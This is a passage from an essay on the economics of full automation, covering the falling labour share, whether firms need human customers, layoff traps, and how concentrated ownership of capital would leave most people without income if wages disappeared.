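A labour share of 4.5 percent could still be a lot of money. If today's total income is 100 and 60 of that goes to wages, an economy twenty times larger would produce 2,000. Workers would receive 4.5 percent of that, or 90, which is 50 percent more than they earn now. Total wages would match today's if the economy were about 13 times its current size, which would take almost 90 years to reach at 3 percent growth, or 14 years at 20 percent. If the labour share fell to 4.5 percent when the economy had grown only fivefold,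 total wages would be 22.5, less than 40 percent of what they are now.

A 50% rise in income, to 90, would not buy workers 50% more of everything. If the price of land also rose twentyfold, they could afford less than a tenth as much land as they can today.

Albrecht calls his 4.5 percent the lowest possible bound, but it follows from two figures he made up for illustration. If only 1 percent of spending went to things with 30 percent human labour in them, the labour share would be 0.3 percent, and the economy would have to grow 200-fold to keep total wages where they are.

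He has evidence that spending has moved towards human work in the past. Americans spent most of their money on goods in 1929 and now spend about two thirds of it on services, where workers generally receive a larger share of the income. The labour share is 67 percent in the industries that buy the most software and 55 percent in those that buy the least. But all this work still needed people, so we can infer little from the evidence about what consumers would choose if machines could do it.

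Trammell considers that situation in his Forethought essay, and begins with a model that favours workers. A person's satisfaction is

10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the amount of machine-made goods she consumes and L the amount of human work. Machines can give her up to 10 units of satisfaction, and people at most 1. Her spending depends on how much another unit of each would add. With L fixed at 1, human work gets 12 percent of her spending when K is 2, 52 percent when K is 5 and 99 percent when K is 10. By that point she has had her fill of machine-made goods, and even a mild liking for concerts outweighs her wish for more of them.

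Trammell nevertheless thinks that the labour share will probably fall towards zero, for several reasons:

- Human work is not the only thing that will stay scarce. Natural beaches, historical artefacts and patented products will too, and people may spend their money on those.
- Human services take up time. Many people already prefer a driverless Waymo to an Uber, and he thinks rich people who prefer it would not take an Uber even if it were free.
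- Inventors keep coming up with new goods. The original Coca-Cola had over half of American soda sales in 1940 and has less than a fifth today, although many people still love it.
- Rich people who compete for status can do it by owning companies or simply by being richer, without employing anyone.

The point about new goods matters most because the model assumes that people will run out of things to want from machines. Trammell writes that an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would then spend nearly everything on songs. A thousand years later, people spend almost none of their income on singers, largely because they can now buy cars and smartphones.

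(Trammell's argument concerns the labour share. He thinks wages themselves may well rise, though he also considers it possible that they would fall to zero, if human services were no longer worth the time they took to consume.)

The strength of the Mongolian example depends on what counts as human work. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas includes not just performers but also teachers, nurses, therapists, childcare workers and hospitality staff, whose attention and warmth are part of what the customer pays for. Spending on many of these services has grown as countries have become richer. He accepts that the labour share may shrink, but not to zero. However, patients have always needed nurses for medical care as well as company, and nobody knows how much they would pay for the company alone.

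Even if people wanted a lot of human service, the money they spent on it might not stay in the human economy. Imas's interviewer on the Dwarkesh Podcast pointed out that people who serve each other will also buy machine-made goods, while machines do not buy coffee from human baristas. Money therefore leaves the human economy and returns only when the machines' owners choose to spend it on people.

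Those who did find work might be well paid. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, show that total labour income can shrink because jobs disappear, while average pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises. A labour share of 4.5 percent could mean modest wages for everyone, or high wages for a few entertainers and none for most people.

### Experiments on human-made goods

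Albrecht supports his view with experiments by Imas and two co-authors. In Imas's work with Kristof Madarasz, the amount people would pay for a product roughly doubled when they learned that some randomly chosen others would not be allowed to buy it. The participants were anonymous, so they couldn't have been showing off. But the product was the same in both cases, and the result would apply equally to a beach house. The finding shows that people like exclusive things, which is compatible with Trammell's prediction that they will spend their money on scarce things other than labour.

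Imas's experiment with Graelin Mandel is more relevant. People bid for physical art prints, some described as human-made and others as made with AI. They valued human-made art 44 percent more when it was the only copy rather than one of many, compared with 21 percent more for AI-generated art. Imas attributes the difference to people's feeling that an AI could always make another copy. This suggests that human work has an advantage when buyers care about owning something unique, but in most purchases they don't.

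In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested whether people would pay more for a human contribution to an ordinary product. They recruited 1,025 Americans online for three studies of a small market in computer games. In the first study, 296 participants each designed three games by giving instructions to an AI coding agent over three rounds, starting from a plain game such as falling blocks. For comparison, an AI wrote a single set of instructions for the same coding agent, with no chance to test or improve the game.

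The participants then acted as customers, stating the most they would pay, up to a dollar, to play someone else's game for at least a minute instead of the plain version. The researchers drew a price at random, and participants paid it only if it was below their stated maximum, so they had no reason to overstate or understate that amount. The game's designer received a bonus equal to what the customer was willing to pay.

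On average, customers would pay 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for games designed by people. In the second study, 180 professionals, including game developers and graphic designers, did better than the amateurs but worse than the AI. This surprised both groups. Before they saw the AI's ideas, amateurs expected customers to pay 9 cents more for their own games than for the AI's, and professionals expected 17 cents more.

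The researchers also told some customers who had designed each game. If people valued human involvement for its own sake, this should have reduced the AI's lead. It did not detectably reduce it. The lead was 6.8 cents among customers who were not told and 6.0 cents among those who were. The customers who were not told could not guess who had designed each game. In the third study, with 549 new customers, telling them that their money would go to the human designer did not help.

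This is fairly strong evidence that a "human-made" label is not enough to sell an ordinary digital product. It is weaker evidence about the services Imas has in mind. The customers never met the designers and played for only about a minute. Even the human-designed games contained code written by AI, so customers were choosing between games made by a person using AI and games made by AI alone. Conlon and Schwardmann say that familiarity between producers and customers might have changed the result, and a regular at a bar does know the bartender. But much paid work consists of making things for strangers, and the experiment gives little reason to expect that buyers would protect that work from automation.

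### Employment in late 2026

Human work has not come close to collapsing so far. The clearest sign of trouble is in American white-collar employment. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report a finding by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

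According to the Burning Glass Institute's summary of *Rough time for office workers* (2026), an item in the newsletter Axios Macro, sectors such as finance, information and business services have been losing jobs since late 2022 even as their output has grown. Together they account for more than 40 percent of American GDP.

AI may be responsible for only part of this, because interest rates also rose and many companies had overhired during the pandemic. The shortfall is also measured against a trend that might not have continued. The evidence about beginners is slightly more specific. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while it barely changed in the economy as a whole.

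AI may be affecting pay too. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025, using data on how much people in each actually used Anthropic's AI model Claude. They found a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth after 2023 in the occupations with the heaviest use, concentrated among the lowest-paid, and no detectable effect on employment. The employment result does not fully match the evidence of missing office jobs, but the two studies cover different groups of workers and measure them differently.

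The 1.5 million missing workers have not lost their jobs but are "not being hired in the first place", according to the study that produced the figure. Similarly, breeders of American farm horses cut back long before most farmers got rid of their working animals. Unlike horses that were never bred, however, graduates who are not hired still have to eat.

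## Does the economy need people as customers?

Unlike horses, people buy things, so it is natural to think that an economy needs them as customers, since production would otherwise have no purpose.

The idea that people are the purpose of an economy can be a moral claim or a description of how markets work. The moral claim is that production ought to serve everyone, because it matters how their lives go. In the descriptive sense, firms make what somebody will pay for, so production serves only people with money, in proportion to what they spend.

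Suppose the farmer who replaced her hired hand with a robot uses some of her new income to keep a riding horse, which eats $5,000 worth of oats a year. The farmhand has found no other work and has no income. Farmers will grow oats for the horse because its owner pays for them, but they won't grow wheat to feed the farmhand, even if he is hungry, because he can't pay for bread.

Today the two senses mostly coincide, because most people have money to spend. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) note in *Gradual Disempowerment* that consumer spending is about 70 percent of American GDP, while wages are around 60 percent. In their example, a customer can buy a cup of coffee whenever she likes because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas all work to supply it, mostly for their own gain. She can pay for it mainly because somebody also pays for her work. Wages can't cover all consumer spending,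 so some of it comes from sources such as property and pensions. But if those wages went to the owners of machines instead, most consumers would lose the income they now spend.

Kulveit and colleagues add that people use their economic power to steer the economy deliberately, for example through strikes and boycotts. But a strike has no force if nobody needs the strikers' labour, and people cannot boycott a product they could not afford anyway.

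### Would firms stop before they ran out of customers?

According to a popular argument, firms cannot automate everyone away because nobody would be left to buy their products. In *When AIs become consumers*, the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff (2025) recalls that even Henry Ford understood his workers had to earn enough to buy a Ford. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas (2026) quotes a similar argument from the author Martin Ford: under full automation, an economy built on mass-market production "must ultimately go into decline" because the people who depend on jobs are also the buyers.

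Imas illustrates the worry with an island of 100 workers and 10 owners, who live on fish and coconuts. Each owner eats ten of each a day and wants no more. When machines take over the fishing and harvesting, the workers earn nothing and buy nothing. The owners still want only 200 items a day in total, so machines that could produce 10,000 sit mostly idle.

Even if mass layoffs would ruin sales in this way, firms might still make them. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) explain why in *The AI Layoff Trap*, using a model of identical firms whose workers are also their customers. In an example with seven firms, and dollar amounts scaled up from the paper's illustrative values, a worker costs $100 a day and an AI that can do her job costs $30, so replacing her saves her employer $70. She replaces 30 percent of her lost pay with other income, so she is $70 poorer. Because she spent half her income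 on the seven firms' products, their combined sales fall by $35. Her former employer loses only a seventh of that, or $5, while its six rivals lose the other $30.

Some jobs are harder to hand over to AI than others. In the model, this cost of integration rises steadily as a firm automates more of its jobs. Let s be the saving per job, ℓ the sales that all firms together lose per job, N the number of firms, and k the rate at which the integration cost rises. Then

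share of jobs each firm automates = (s − ℓ/N)/k

share that would maximise the firms' total profit = (s − ℓ)/k

If k is 100, each firm automates 65 percent of its jobs, although all seven would earn the most if each stopped at 35 percent. Compared with no automation, profit per original job rises by about $6 at 35 percent but by less than $2 at 65 percent. Workers are also worse off at 65 percent because more of them are out of a job.

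Every manager in the model foresees this loss of sales but automates anyway, because keeping a worker costs a firm $70 in savings and protects only $5 of its own sales, whatever its rivals do. A monopolist would bear the whole $35 loss and stop automating at 35 percent. With very many firms, each would ignore almost all of the loss and automate 70 percent, twice the share that is best for them as a group.

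The outcome is worse if AI is only slightly cheaper than people but easy to integrate everywhere. Suppose AI costs $70 per job, so each layoff saves $30, but reduces total sales by $35. All seven firms still replace everyone, and each ends up $5 per job poorer than if none had.

So the popular argument gives little reason to expect firms to hold back from automating. Whether automation would hurt profits depends on what owners do with the money that layoffs save. In the basic model they spend none of it on the firms' products, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also consider owners who spend some. In the example where each layoff saves $70, owners who spent half of that on these products would exactly replace the $35 in lost spending. Where a layoff saves only $30, even spending all of it would not make up the loss.

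The model has only one sector, so if an owner spends her savings on a yacht, the money counts as lost. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this makes their result conservative, because laid-off workers would cut their spending in every sector. But owners can spend in every sector too, and the total should include the yacht builder's gain. Even in the model, prices fall until those who still have money buy everything firms produce, which in the basic version is as much as before.

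Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas warn of the trap but do not claim that it has already caused a crisis. They suggest looking for profits that fall during mass layoffs, which would be hard to explain without the trap, but they write that layoffs have not yet been large or fast enough for this effect to show.

### When keeping workers pays only if others do

In the layoff trap, a firm does best by automating even if all its rivals keep their workers. *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) describes a situation where a firm does better to keep its workers if its rivals keep theirs. It models a region with law offices, design studios and similar firms, all of which already use AI. Each firm decides whether to keep a team of specialists working with the AI. A team improves the service, so the firm can charge more and AI fees take a smaller share of sales. But the firm has to pay the team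 whether business is good or bad.

Suppose AI fees take 20 cents of each dollar of sales at a firm with a team and 50 cents at a firm without one. A team costs $100,000 a year, and its members spend half of that at the region's firms. Customers from elsewhere spend $300,000 a year at each firm, so sales per firm are $350,000 if all the firms keep their teams and $300,000 if none does. The table shows what one firm earns in a year, using these figures, which are invented but fit the model.

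| | Other firms keep their teams | Other firms automate |
|---|---|---|
| This firm keeps its team | $180,000 | $140,000 |
| This firm automates | $175,000 | $150,000 |

This firm earns more by doing what the others do, whether they keep their teams or automate. Both outcomes are therefore stable, although every firm earns $30,000 more when all of them keep their teams. Once all have automated, a firm that rebuilt its team alone would lose $10,000 a year. Because firms reorganise at different times, expectations can decide which outcome the region reaches. A firm that expects its neighbours to lay people off expects a smaller market, so it lays people off too.

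Banerjee and Wang consider owners who live outside the region and spend their profits elsewhere, as in the table, and owners who live in the region and spend their profits there, as workers would. The trap can persist even with local owners, because automated firms send more of each dollar to an AI supplier outside the region. Falling wages make the trap less likely but don't eliminate it.

The important assumption for a world of full automation is that a human team improves the service. If AI alone did equally good work, the team would add nothing to the firm's margin, and each firm would automate regardless of what its neighbours did.

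Spending falls in the first model because money leaves the sector, and in the second because it leaves the region. Money cannot leave the world economy. The fees that a law office pays to an AI company become somebody's income, and the effect on total spending depends on how that person uses it.

### The accounts of an economy without wages

A hypothetical economy with no government or foreign trade produces 100 a year, of which 60 goes to wages and 40 to profits. Workers spend everything they earn, while owners consume 10 and invest 30. Then machines take over all the work, and owners use their larger income to consume 40 and invest 60.

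| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 0 |
| Profits | 40 | 100 |
| Total income | 100 | 100 |
| Workers' consumption | 60 | 0 |
| Owners' consumption | 10 | 40 |
| Investment | 30 | 60 |
| Total spending | 100 | 100 |

Firms still sell 100 in total, even though the former workers buy nothing. Consumption has fallen from 70 to 40, and owners now do all of it. The other 60 is spent on machines, buildings and power stations.

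However, accounts also balance in a slump. If owners consumed 40 but wanted to invest only 10, firms would sell 50 and total income would fall to 50. The table shows that an economy can sell all its output without wage earners, but not that owners would want to spend enough to buy it.

In Imas's first numerical example, which leaves out investment, workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar they receive and owners spend 20 cents. When the labour share falls from 60 to 5 percent, output drops from 100 to about 52, although the economy could produce far more than before. When he includes investment, investment would have to rise from 15 to more than 50 percent of output to keep output at 100. He considers this unrealistic unless many new profitable projects appear, and without them output falls to about 37.

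He still concludes that AI will probably not shrink the economy. People have always found new things to want, and he expects governments to step in before output falls. Full automation might also create the missing projects. If Trammell and Patel are right that robots would stay useful as their numbers grew, there would be good reason to keep building them.

Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, model an economy in which people still do some of the work. Workers spend all their wages. Owners save a growing part of their income as they get richer, because they like having wealth as well as spending it. If AI shifts income from workers to owners and the central bank does nothing, consumption falls, firms expect weak sales and cut investment, and the economy slumps. If the central bank maintains full employment, which may require lower interest rates, the same AI produces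 a boom. Investment rises first, and workers eventually consume more than before, because output has grown more than their share of it has shrunk.

The central bank might fail, since it may need interest rates below zero. Fornaro and Wolf do not predict a slump, and think policy may decide between the two outcomes. Their view seems a better account of missing customers than the idea of an automatic brake. A shortage of spending would be a serious problem, but lower interest rates or government purchases could relieve it without giving money to people who had lost their wages.

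### Luxuries, governments and robots that mine steel

The owners on Imas's island stop at ten fish. Rich people in a larger economy could go on to buy things that take much more work to produce. In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines an economy that has spread across the galaxy but still serves only a few billion people. He compares it to the businesses that bring the super-rich water from particular glaciers, except that "the glaciers are on Pluto". A few owners with tastes like these could consume the 40 in the table, or all 100. Some might prefer things made by people, which would return part of the money to workers.

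Governments are customers too. A state that taxed 30 of the 100 could spend it on weapons, roads or research, or give it to people without wages, who would then buy food and clothes. Firms would sell 30 worth of goods either way, so firms as a whole would have no commercial reason to prefer that the money go to people.

Firms also buy from one another. Economists leave most of these sales out of total output because the price of a robot, for example, already includes the cost of the steel in it. But a robot that a firm buys and keeps using counts as investment, which is part of total output. In the second column of the table, purchases like this make up 60 of the 100.

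More than a century ago, the economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky imagined an extreme case in which machines had replaced every worker except one, who kept them all running (quoted in Bukharin's *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital*, 1925). The capitalists would consume part of the output and use the rest to expand production. If they chose to consume very little, coal and iron would go into producing more coal and iron until the deposits ran out. He did not think this would happen smoothly in practice. In a passage quoted by Rosa Luxemburg, he wrote that supply would match demand, however little people consumed, if planners had full information and could move labour and capital freely between industries.

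Bukharin, a Bolshevik theorist, thought this absurd. He argued that if the machines helped make consumer goods, they would make far more than the capitalists could consume, and if they made only coal and iron to produce more coal and iron, the last worker's labor would be pointless. The first objection depends on how much owners want, as in the island problem. The second is a good moral objection, since production that never benefits anyone is a waste, but firms will still supply pointless things if people pay for them.

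Alexander describes a similar loop with two companies. One uses steel to make mining robots, and the other uses mining robots to produce steel. Each accepts the other's product as payment, and they could expand forever without anyone else wanting either product. He doubts this would happen, because the first companies had to sell to people, later ones sold to those companies, and so on. Every company should therefore serve human demand, directly or indirectly, unless a loop forms by accident. He also suggests, less confidently, that if companies own other companies, the chain of ownership must end with human shareholders.

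He sees no reason why a rich person would pay to set up such a loop, but Fornaro and Wolf's model suggests one. They assume, based on research into how the richest 1 percent save, that the very rich value wealth for its own sake. If so, an owner might finance steel and robots that nobody will ever consume, because they make her richer. A human would then be at the end of the chain of ownership, as Alexander expects, but that would not help the farmhand buy bread.

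Production could also drift away from human needs by accident. Alexander mentions plans for floating platforms halfway between New York and London that would let traders exploit tiny delays in financial markets, and says he isn't sure whose needs they would serve. If a hundred layers of companies separated a mine from any human customer, and each served the next slightly badly, the mine's output might have little to do with what people wanted.

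### Why bread is final and electricity is not

Economic statistics seem to give people a special place because they divide purchases into final and intermediate ones. *Final consumption expenditure (P.3)*, an extract from an older set of European accounting rules, ties final consumption to people's needs or wants, including the collective needs of a community. It includes food that a farming family grows and eats. By this standard, a farmhand's bread is final consumption, even though it also keeps him fit for work. A robot's electricity is an intermediate input, and so are the oats fed to a plough horse. Oats that an owner feeds to a horse she rides for fun are final consumption.

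Standard economics treats people as agents who consume and machines as objects people invest in. In *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018), Anton Korinek questions this division and describes both people and machines as things that use up resources to maintain themselves or multiply, and that contribute work. In his model, an economy of only machines can function. In *Humans, AIAs, and the Return of Malthus* (2018), he calls it a fallacy that "humans are necessary to provide demand for goods".

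His model shows only that such an economy is possible, not that it is likely. Someone or something would still have to control the machines' income and choose to spend it on more machines. Rushkoff imagines AIs doing this themselves, earning cryptocurrency and spending it on energy and computer memory, but they would have to hold property to do so.

There is a good moral reason to treat bread and electricity differently, because going without bread harms a farmhand and, as far as anyone knows, going without power does not harm a robot. But the accounting rules only record purchases. If statisticians began to count a robot's electricity as final consumption, people would still buy and sell the same things.

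### Rich but unimportant, or simply poor

Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways people could lose their influence as customers. In one, which they call relative disempowerment, people stay well off through property or government payments, while a growing share of the economy serves other purposes. Suppose output grows from 100 to 1,000 and consumer spending from 70 to 140. With the same population and prices, people can buy twice as much, but they direct 14 percent of the economy, down from 70 percent.

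In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy as a whole is rich. AI companies might outbid them for land and energy, as with the tenant farmer whose rent rises when companies want his fields for data centres. Kulveit and colleagues also worry about supply chains. A port or a fertiliser plant needs enough paying customers to cover its costs, and if people's spending became too small, firms might close it or use it for something more profitable. Food could then become scarce even for those who still had some money. Other things, such as entertainment in virtual worlds, might remain plentiful because the computing they need would be cheap.

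## Who owns capital now, and could they live on it?

On average, American households own enough to live on without wages. In mid-2026, their total net worth (what they own minus what they owe) was $195.9 trillion, according to Federal Reserve figures in Megaw's *Oregon’s Top 1% Take 58% of Capital Gains* (2026). Divided equally among the country's roughly 135 million households, this wealth would come to about $1.45 million each. At a 4 percent annual return, each household would receive $58,000 a year.

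The actual division is very different. The table multiplies that total by each group's share, using Federal Reserve estimates reported in Beren (2026), *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*.

| Households | Share of wealth | Average wealth | Yearly income at 4 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 32.5% | $47 million | $1.9 million |
| Next 9% | 36.4% | $5.9 million | $235,000 |
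| Next 40% | 28.8% | $1.04 million | $42,000 |
| Poorest 50% | 2.3% | $67,000 | $2,700 |

(The averages are slightly too high, because the national total also includes the assets of nonprofit organisations.)

The richest 1 percent hold their largest share of wealth since the series began in 1989. The wealth of the top 0.1 percent has more than doubled since 2019, while that of the rest of the top 1 percent has grown by 68 percent (Osmonbekov 2026, *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich*). The poorest half's share of wealth peaked at 4.1 percent in 1992 and fell below 1 percent after the housing crash of the late 2000s.

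The averages also hide large differences within each group. A household with $1 million is wealthier than about four in five American families (Liverance 2026, *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead of 4 in 5 American*). So only about one family in five could draw $40,000 a year by withdrawing 4 percent of its wealth, and many of those would have to sell their homes first. Trammell and Patel write that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, having borrowed against future wages. Without those wages, the borrowers could not repay their debts.

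### How unequal is wealth compared with income?

Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is the average income difference between two randomly chosen households, divided by twice the average income. It is 0 if every household has the same income and almost 1 if one household in a large country has all the income. If the average income is 100, a coefficient of 0.42 means that two random households differ by 84 on average.

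Trammell and Patel give a Gini coefficient of 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth, and they estimate well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. The highest Gini coefficient on record for any country's income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel say that the United States is more unequal than other rich countries, but that wealth has been much more concentrated than income in every time and place with records.

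The Federal Reserve's figures allow a rough check on the 0.75. The coefficient would be 0.75 even if every household had the average wealth of its group in the table. Wealth is also unequal within each group, so the true figure must be higher. Trammell and Patel's original figure of 0.83 may have been closer. It came from a report by the bank UBS, and they replaced it after UBS took the report offline.

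Wages are more equal than income from capital partly because everyone has exactly one brain, as Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) put it in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. Nobody can accumulate brains or leave them to their children, the way families can accumulate capital over generations. Growiec and his co-authors expect ownership of AI to be even more concentrated than that of other capital, since only a few companies can afford to train the most advanced models.

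If wages disappeared and everyone owned the same mix of assets, the US Gini coefficient for income would rise from 0.42 to about 0.75. Trammell and Patel expect it to rise further because poorer people mostly own things that automation will not make more valuable.

### Houses and shares

About half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans is real estate, mostly their own homes. Trammell and Patel argue that hardly any form of capital is worse placed to gain from automation than a cheap house, because it does not help produce computers, robots or energy. Very rich people might bid up the price of the world's most beautiful beach, but they would have no use for a million family homes around Kansas City.

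Land might become valuable if companies needed it for solar panels and robot factories, but land makes up little of the value of most houses. The price of the median American house, $411,000, would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Buyers pay mainly for the building, which wears out, and, in cities, for being near other people, which would presumably be worth less if nobody had to commute to a job.

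A house is somewhere to live as well as an investment. A couple who spend $40,000 a year, including $15,000 in rent, would need only $25,000 plus repairs and property tax if they owned their home. At a 4 percent return, saving that rent is worth as much to them as $375,000 in shares. But owning the home does not give them cash for food, and their position is much less secure if they have a mortgage. A woman who owes $250,000 on a $300,000 house loses 90 percent of her equity if house prices fall by 15 percent. If she loses the wages that paid the mortgage, the lender can take the house.

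Shares are a more direct claim on automated production. Trammell and Patel expect the dividends from a fund that owns the whole stock market to rise, even if share prices do not. But 42 percent of American families had no shares in 2022, even through a retirement account. Trammell and Patel noted that this fraction had been falling, but it has since risen to 44 percent, according to the Federal Reserve survey results in Beren's *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025* (2026).

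In the same survey, 19 percent of families owned shares directly, outside funds and retirement accounts. The median holding among them was $30,000, which would bring in $1,200 a year at 4 percent. The average was $524,300, because a few families owned far more.

The poorest half of households own 1.1 percent of all corporate shares and investment funds (St. Louis Fed, *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Bottom*, 2026), while the richest 1 percent own about 51 percent. The richest 0.1 percent own $13.3 trillion in shares and funds (St. Louis Fed, *Corporate Equities And Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 0.1%*, 2026). That is nearly four times the $3.4 trillion that the poorest half hold in all financial assets, including bank deposits (St. Louis Fed, *Financial Assets Held by the Bottom 50%*, 2026).

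### Why small savers miss the fastest growth

Many AI companies are private, so their shares do not trade on a public exchange. Trammell and Patel observed that the Sultan of Oman could buy a stake in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, but an American could not buy one directly through an ordinary retirement account. Much of each year's economic growth comes from small companies that expand very quickly, usually before they list their shares. Private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent in the most recent figures Trammell and Patel found.

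They attribute this mainly to the growing importance of ideas and software. An investor can inspect a warehouse to value it, but she can't value a secret algorithm, and publishing it would give it to the company's rivals. Large investors can afford to investigate. If an investigation costs $100,000 (an invented figure), that is 0.1 percent of a $100 million investment but ten times a $10,000 one.

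Small savers are not completely shut out of private companies. Public companies own stakes in private ones, as Microsoft does in OpenAI, and a private company may eventually list its shares, though by then the price includes the early growth. But companies pay to list so they can reach many more investors. Trammell and Patel argue that if a few people owned nearly everything, companies would have little reason to list, because everyone else would have so little to invest.

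Owning a stake in an AI developer may matter less than it seems. The builders of a new technology often don't make most of the money from it. Railways, for example, mostly enriched people who could now ship their goods more cheaply. Someone with a fund that held shares in every public company could do well without owning any AI developer, provided the companies that gained from AI were public.

### How much capital replaces a wage?

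The capital someone needs in order to live without working is

capital = yearly spending ÷ yearly return

where the return is after inflation. An income of $40,000 takes $1,000,000 at 4 percent or $400,000 at 10 percent. Trammell and Patel think that returns in a fully automated economy will probably be many times higher than 5 percent. At 100 percent, $40,000 would be enough. But someone who has nothing gets nothing at any return.

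A household that spends its whole return keeps the same wealth, but its share of a growing economy shrinks as new wealth goes to others. This is called dilution. Suppose a household has $1 million and earns a 10 percent return each year, while the economy grows by 8 percent a year. It can spend $100,000 a year forever, but after 36 years the economy is 16 times larger, so the household's share is a sixteenth of what it was.

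To keep its share, the family's wealth must also grow by 8 percent, which means reinvesting $80,000 in the first year and spending only $20,000. In general,

spending that keeps pace = (return − growth) × wealth

A family that wanted to spend $40,000 a year while keeping its wealth growing as fast as the economy would need $2 million. If the economy grew as fast as the return on that wealth, the family would have to reinvest the entire return to keep pace, leaving nothing to spend.

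The family that keeps pace doubles its spending every nine years and overtakes the other family's $100,000 after 21 years. But a family with $400,000 and no wages would have to start at $8,000 a year, which is too little to live on while its spending grows.

$100,000 will buy as much bread in 36 years as it does now, so falling behind does not make anyone hungry. But people who fall behind can afford less of what becomes more expensive as others get richer, such as land, and they have less influence over what the economy produces.

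### Why the gaps could keep growing

Trammell and Patel argue that income inequality after full automation would settle at some high level, with a Gini coefficient of perhaps 0.95, if everyone paid the same tax rate, had no financial shocks, saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return. They expect saving rates and returns to differ from person to person.

Suppose two families earn 10 percent a year, one on $400,000 and the other on $4 million. The first needs all $40,000 to live on, so its wealth never grows. The second earns $400,000, spends a quarter of it and reinvests the rest. After 30 years of this, the second family will have $35 million, nearly 90 times as much as the first, up from 10 times at the start. It will also be spending almost nine times as much as when it started.

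The cost of necessities is probably not the main reason the rich save more, since Trammell and Patel point out that even among the rich, people with higher incomes save more. But any lasting difference in saving would have the same effect, whatever caused it.

Differences in returns also compound. Piketty found that the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones between 1980 and 2010, which he attributed to better managers and a wider choice of investments. If one fortune earns 12 percent a year, another earns 10, and neither owner spends anything, the ratio of the first to the second grows 2.5-fold in 50 years and sixfold in a century.

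Even people with the same savings and opportunities could end up with very different amounts of wealth because they take different risks. Suppose an investment either doubles or halves each year with equal odds. Someone who puts everything into it typically ends up about where she started, because a good year and a bad year cancel out. Someone who puts in half of her money each year and keeps the rest in cash gains 50 percent in a good year and loses 25 percent in a bad one, so she is 12.5 percent ahead after one of each. The Kelly rule, a formula for maximising long-run growth, recommends investing half in this case. Trammell and Patel write that, given enough time, people who invest in roughly this way will almost certainly own nearly everything.

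Until now, wages have worked against this spiral, because machines needed workers and accumulating more machines pushed wages up. People with no inheritance could also found companies, and their new fortunes displaced old ones. Neither would happen if AIs did all the work, including the founding of companies. (Economists still disagree about whether nearly all income would then go to capital.)

Growiec and colleagues do not expect such a spiral. They assume, as a baseline they do not test, that inequality among owners of the same kind of asset stays constant, so overall inequality rises only because income moves from labour to capital and AI. Trammell and Patel's reasons for expecting unequal saving and returns seem plausible, though how fast the gaps would widen depends on the size of those differences.

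### Families that spend their capital

A family with $500,000 and a 10 percent annual return can spend $50,000 a year forever. If it spends $60,000 a year, the money runs out in about 19 years. Today the family could then get jobs and start saving again, but without wages it could recover only if somebody gave it money. In the past, heirs who squandered fortunes helped limit inequality, but Trammell and Patel expect families to guard against such losses with trusts that restrict what heirs can spend.

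Bad luck could have the same result as extravagance. In October 2025, 63 percent of American adults could have covered a $400 emergency with cash or its equivalent, according to *Fed Survey Finds Americans Still Feel Financially Stable Despite Inflation Pressures* (2026). The rest would have had to borrow or sell something, or could not have paid at all.

Young adults would be in a particularly weak position because they usually start with very little and build up savings from their wages. American families headed by someone aged 75 or older are now the wealthiest age group, and the youngest families have become poorer since 2022, according to ABC News' *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds* (2026). Without wages, young adults' wealth would depend on how much their parents had, how many children shared it, and when they received it. If people lived much longer,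 heirs might wait most of their lives for it.

Present differences in wealth between groups would then tend to persist, because children in poorer groups could not make up the difference by earning more. The median wealth of Black American households has fallen by a quarter since 2022, while that of nearly all other racial and ethnic groups has grown (DeSilver 2026, *The Median Wealth of Black U.S. Households Has Fallen by a Quarter*).

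### Countries with little capital

For about 75 years, the world's poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. A company that builds a clothing factory in Bangladesh can use much the same sewing machines as one in Italy, but it pays its workers far less. The machines make those workers more productive, and wages rise. Trammell and Patel, following Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, argue that poor countries could no longer catch up this way if robots replaced the workers, since cheap labour would no longer attract companies.

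Each country's income would then depend mainly on how much capital its people already had. If one country had $300,000 of capital per person, another had $10,000, and both earned a 10 percent annual return, their yearly incomes would be $30,000 and $1,000 per person. If both reinvested the same fraction of that income, the first would stay 30 times as rich as the second.

Natural resources could help a few countries. American firms are building data centres in the Gulf states because of their oil. But the owners of natural resources receive only about 5 percent of the world's income, so even if the poorest countries owned all of those resources, they would not receive a large share of it. Foreigners also own many of the resources already (about half in South Africa).

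A poor country could also fill up with robots without its people becoming rich. If the robots earned 100 and foreigners owned 60 percent of them, residents would receive 40. The country's government could tax the robots, but the owners might then build the next ones in another country.

### Would everyone be better off anyway?

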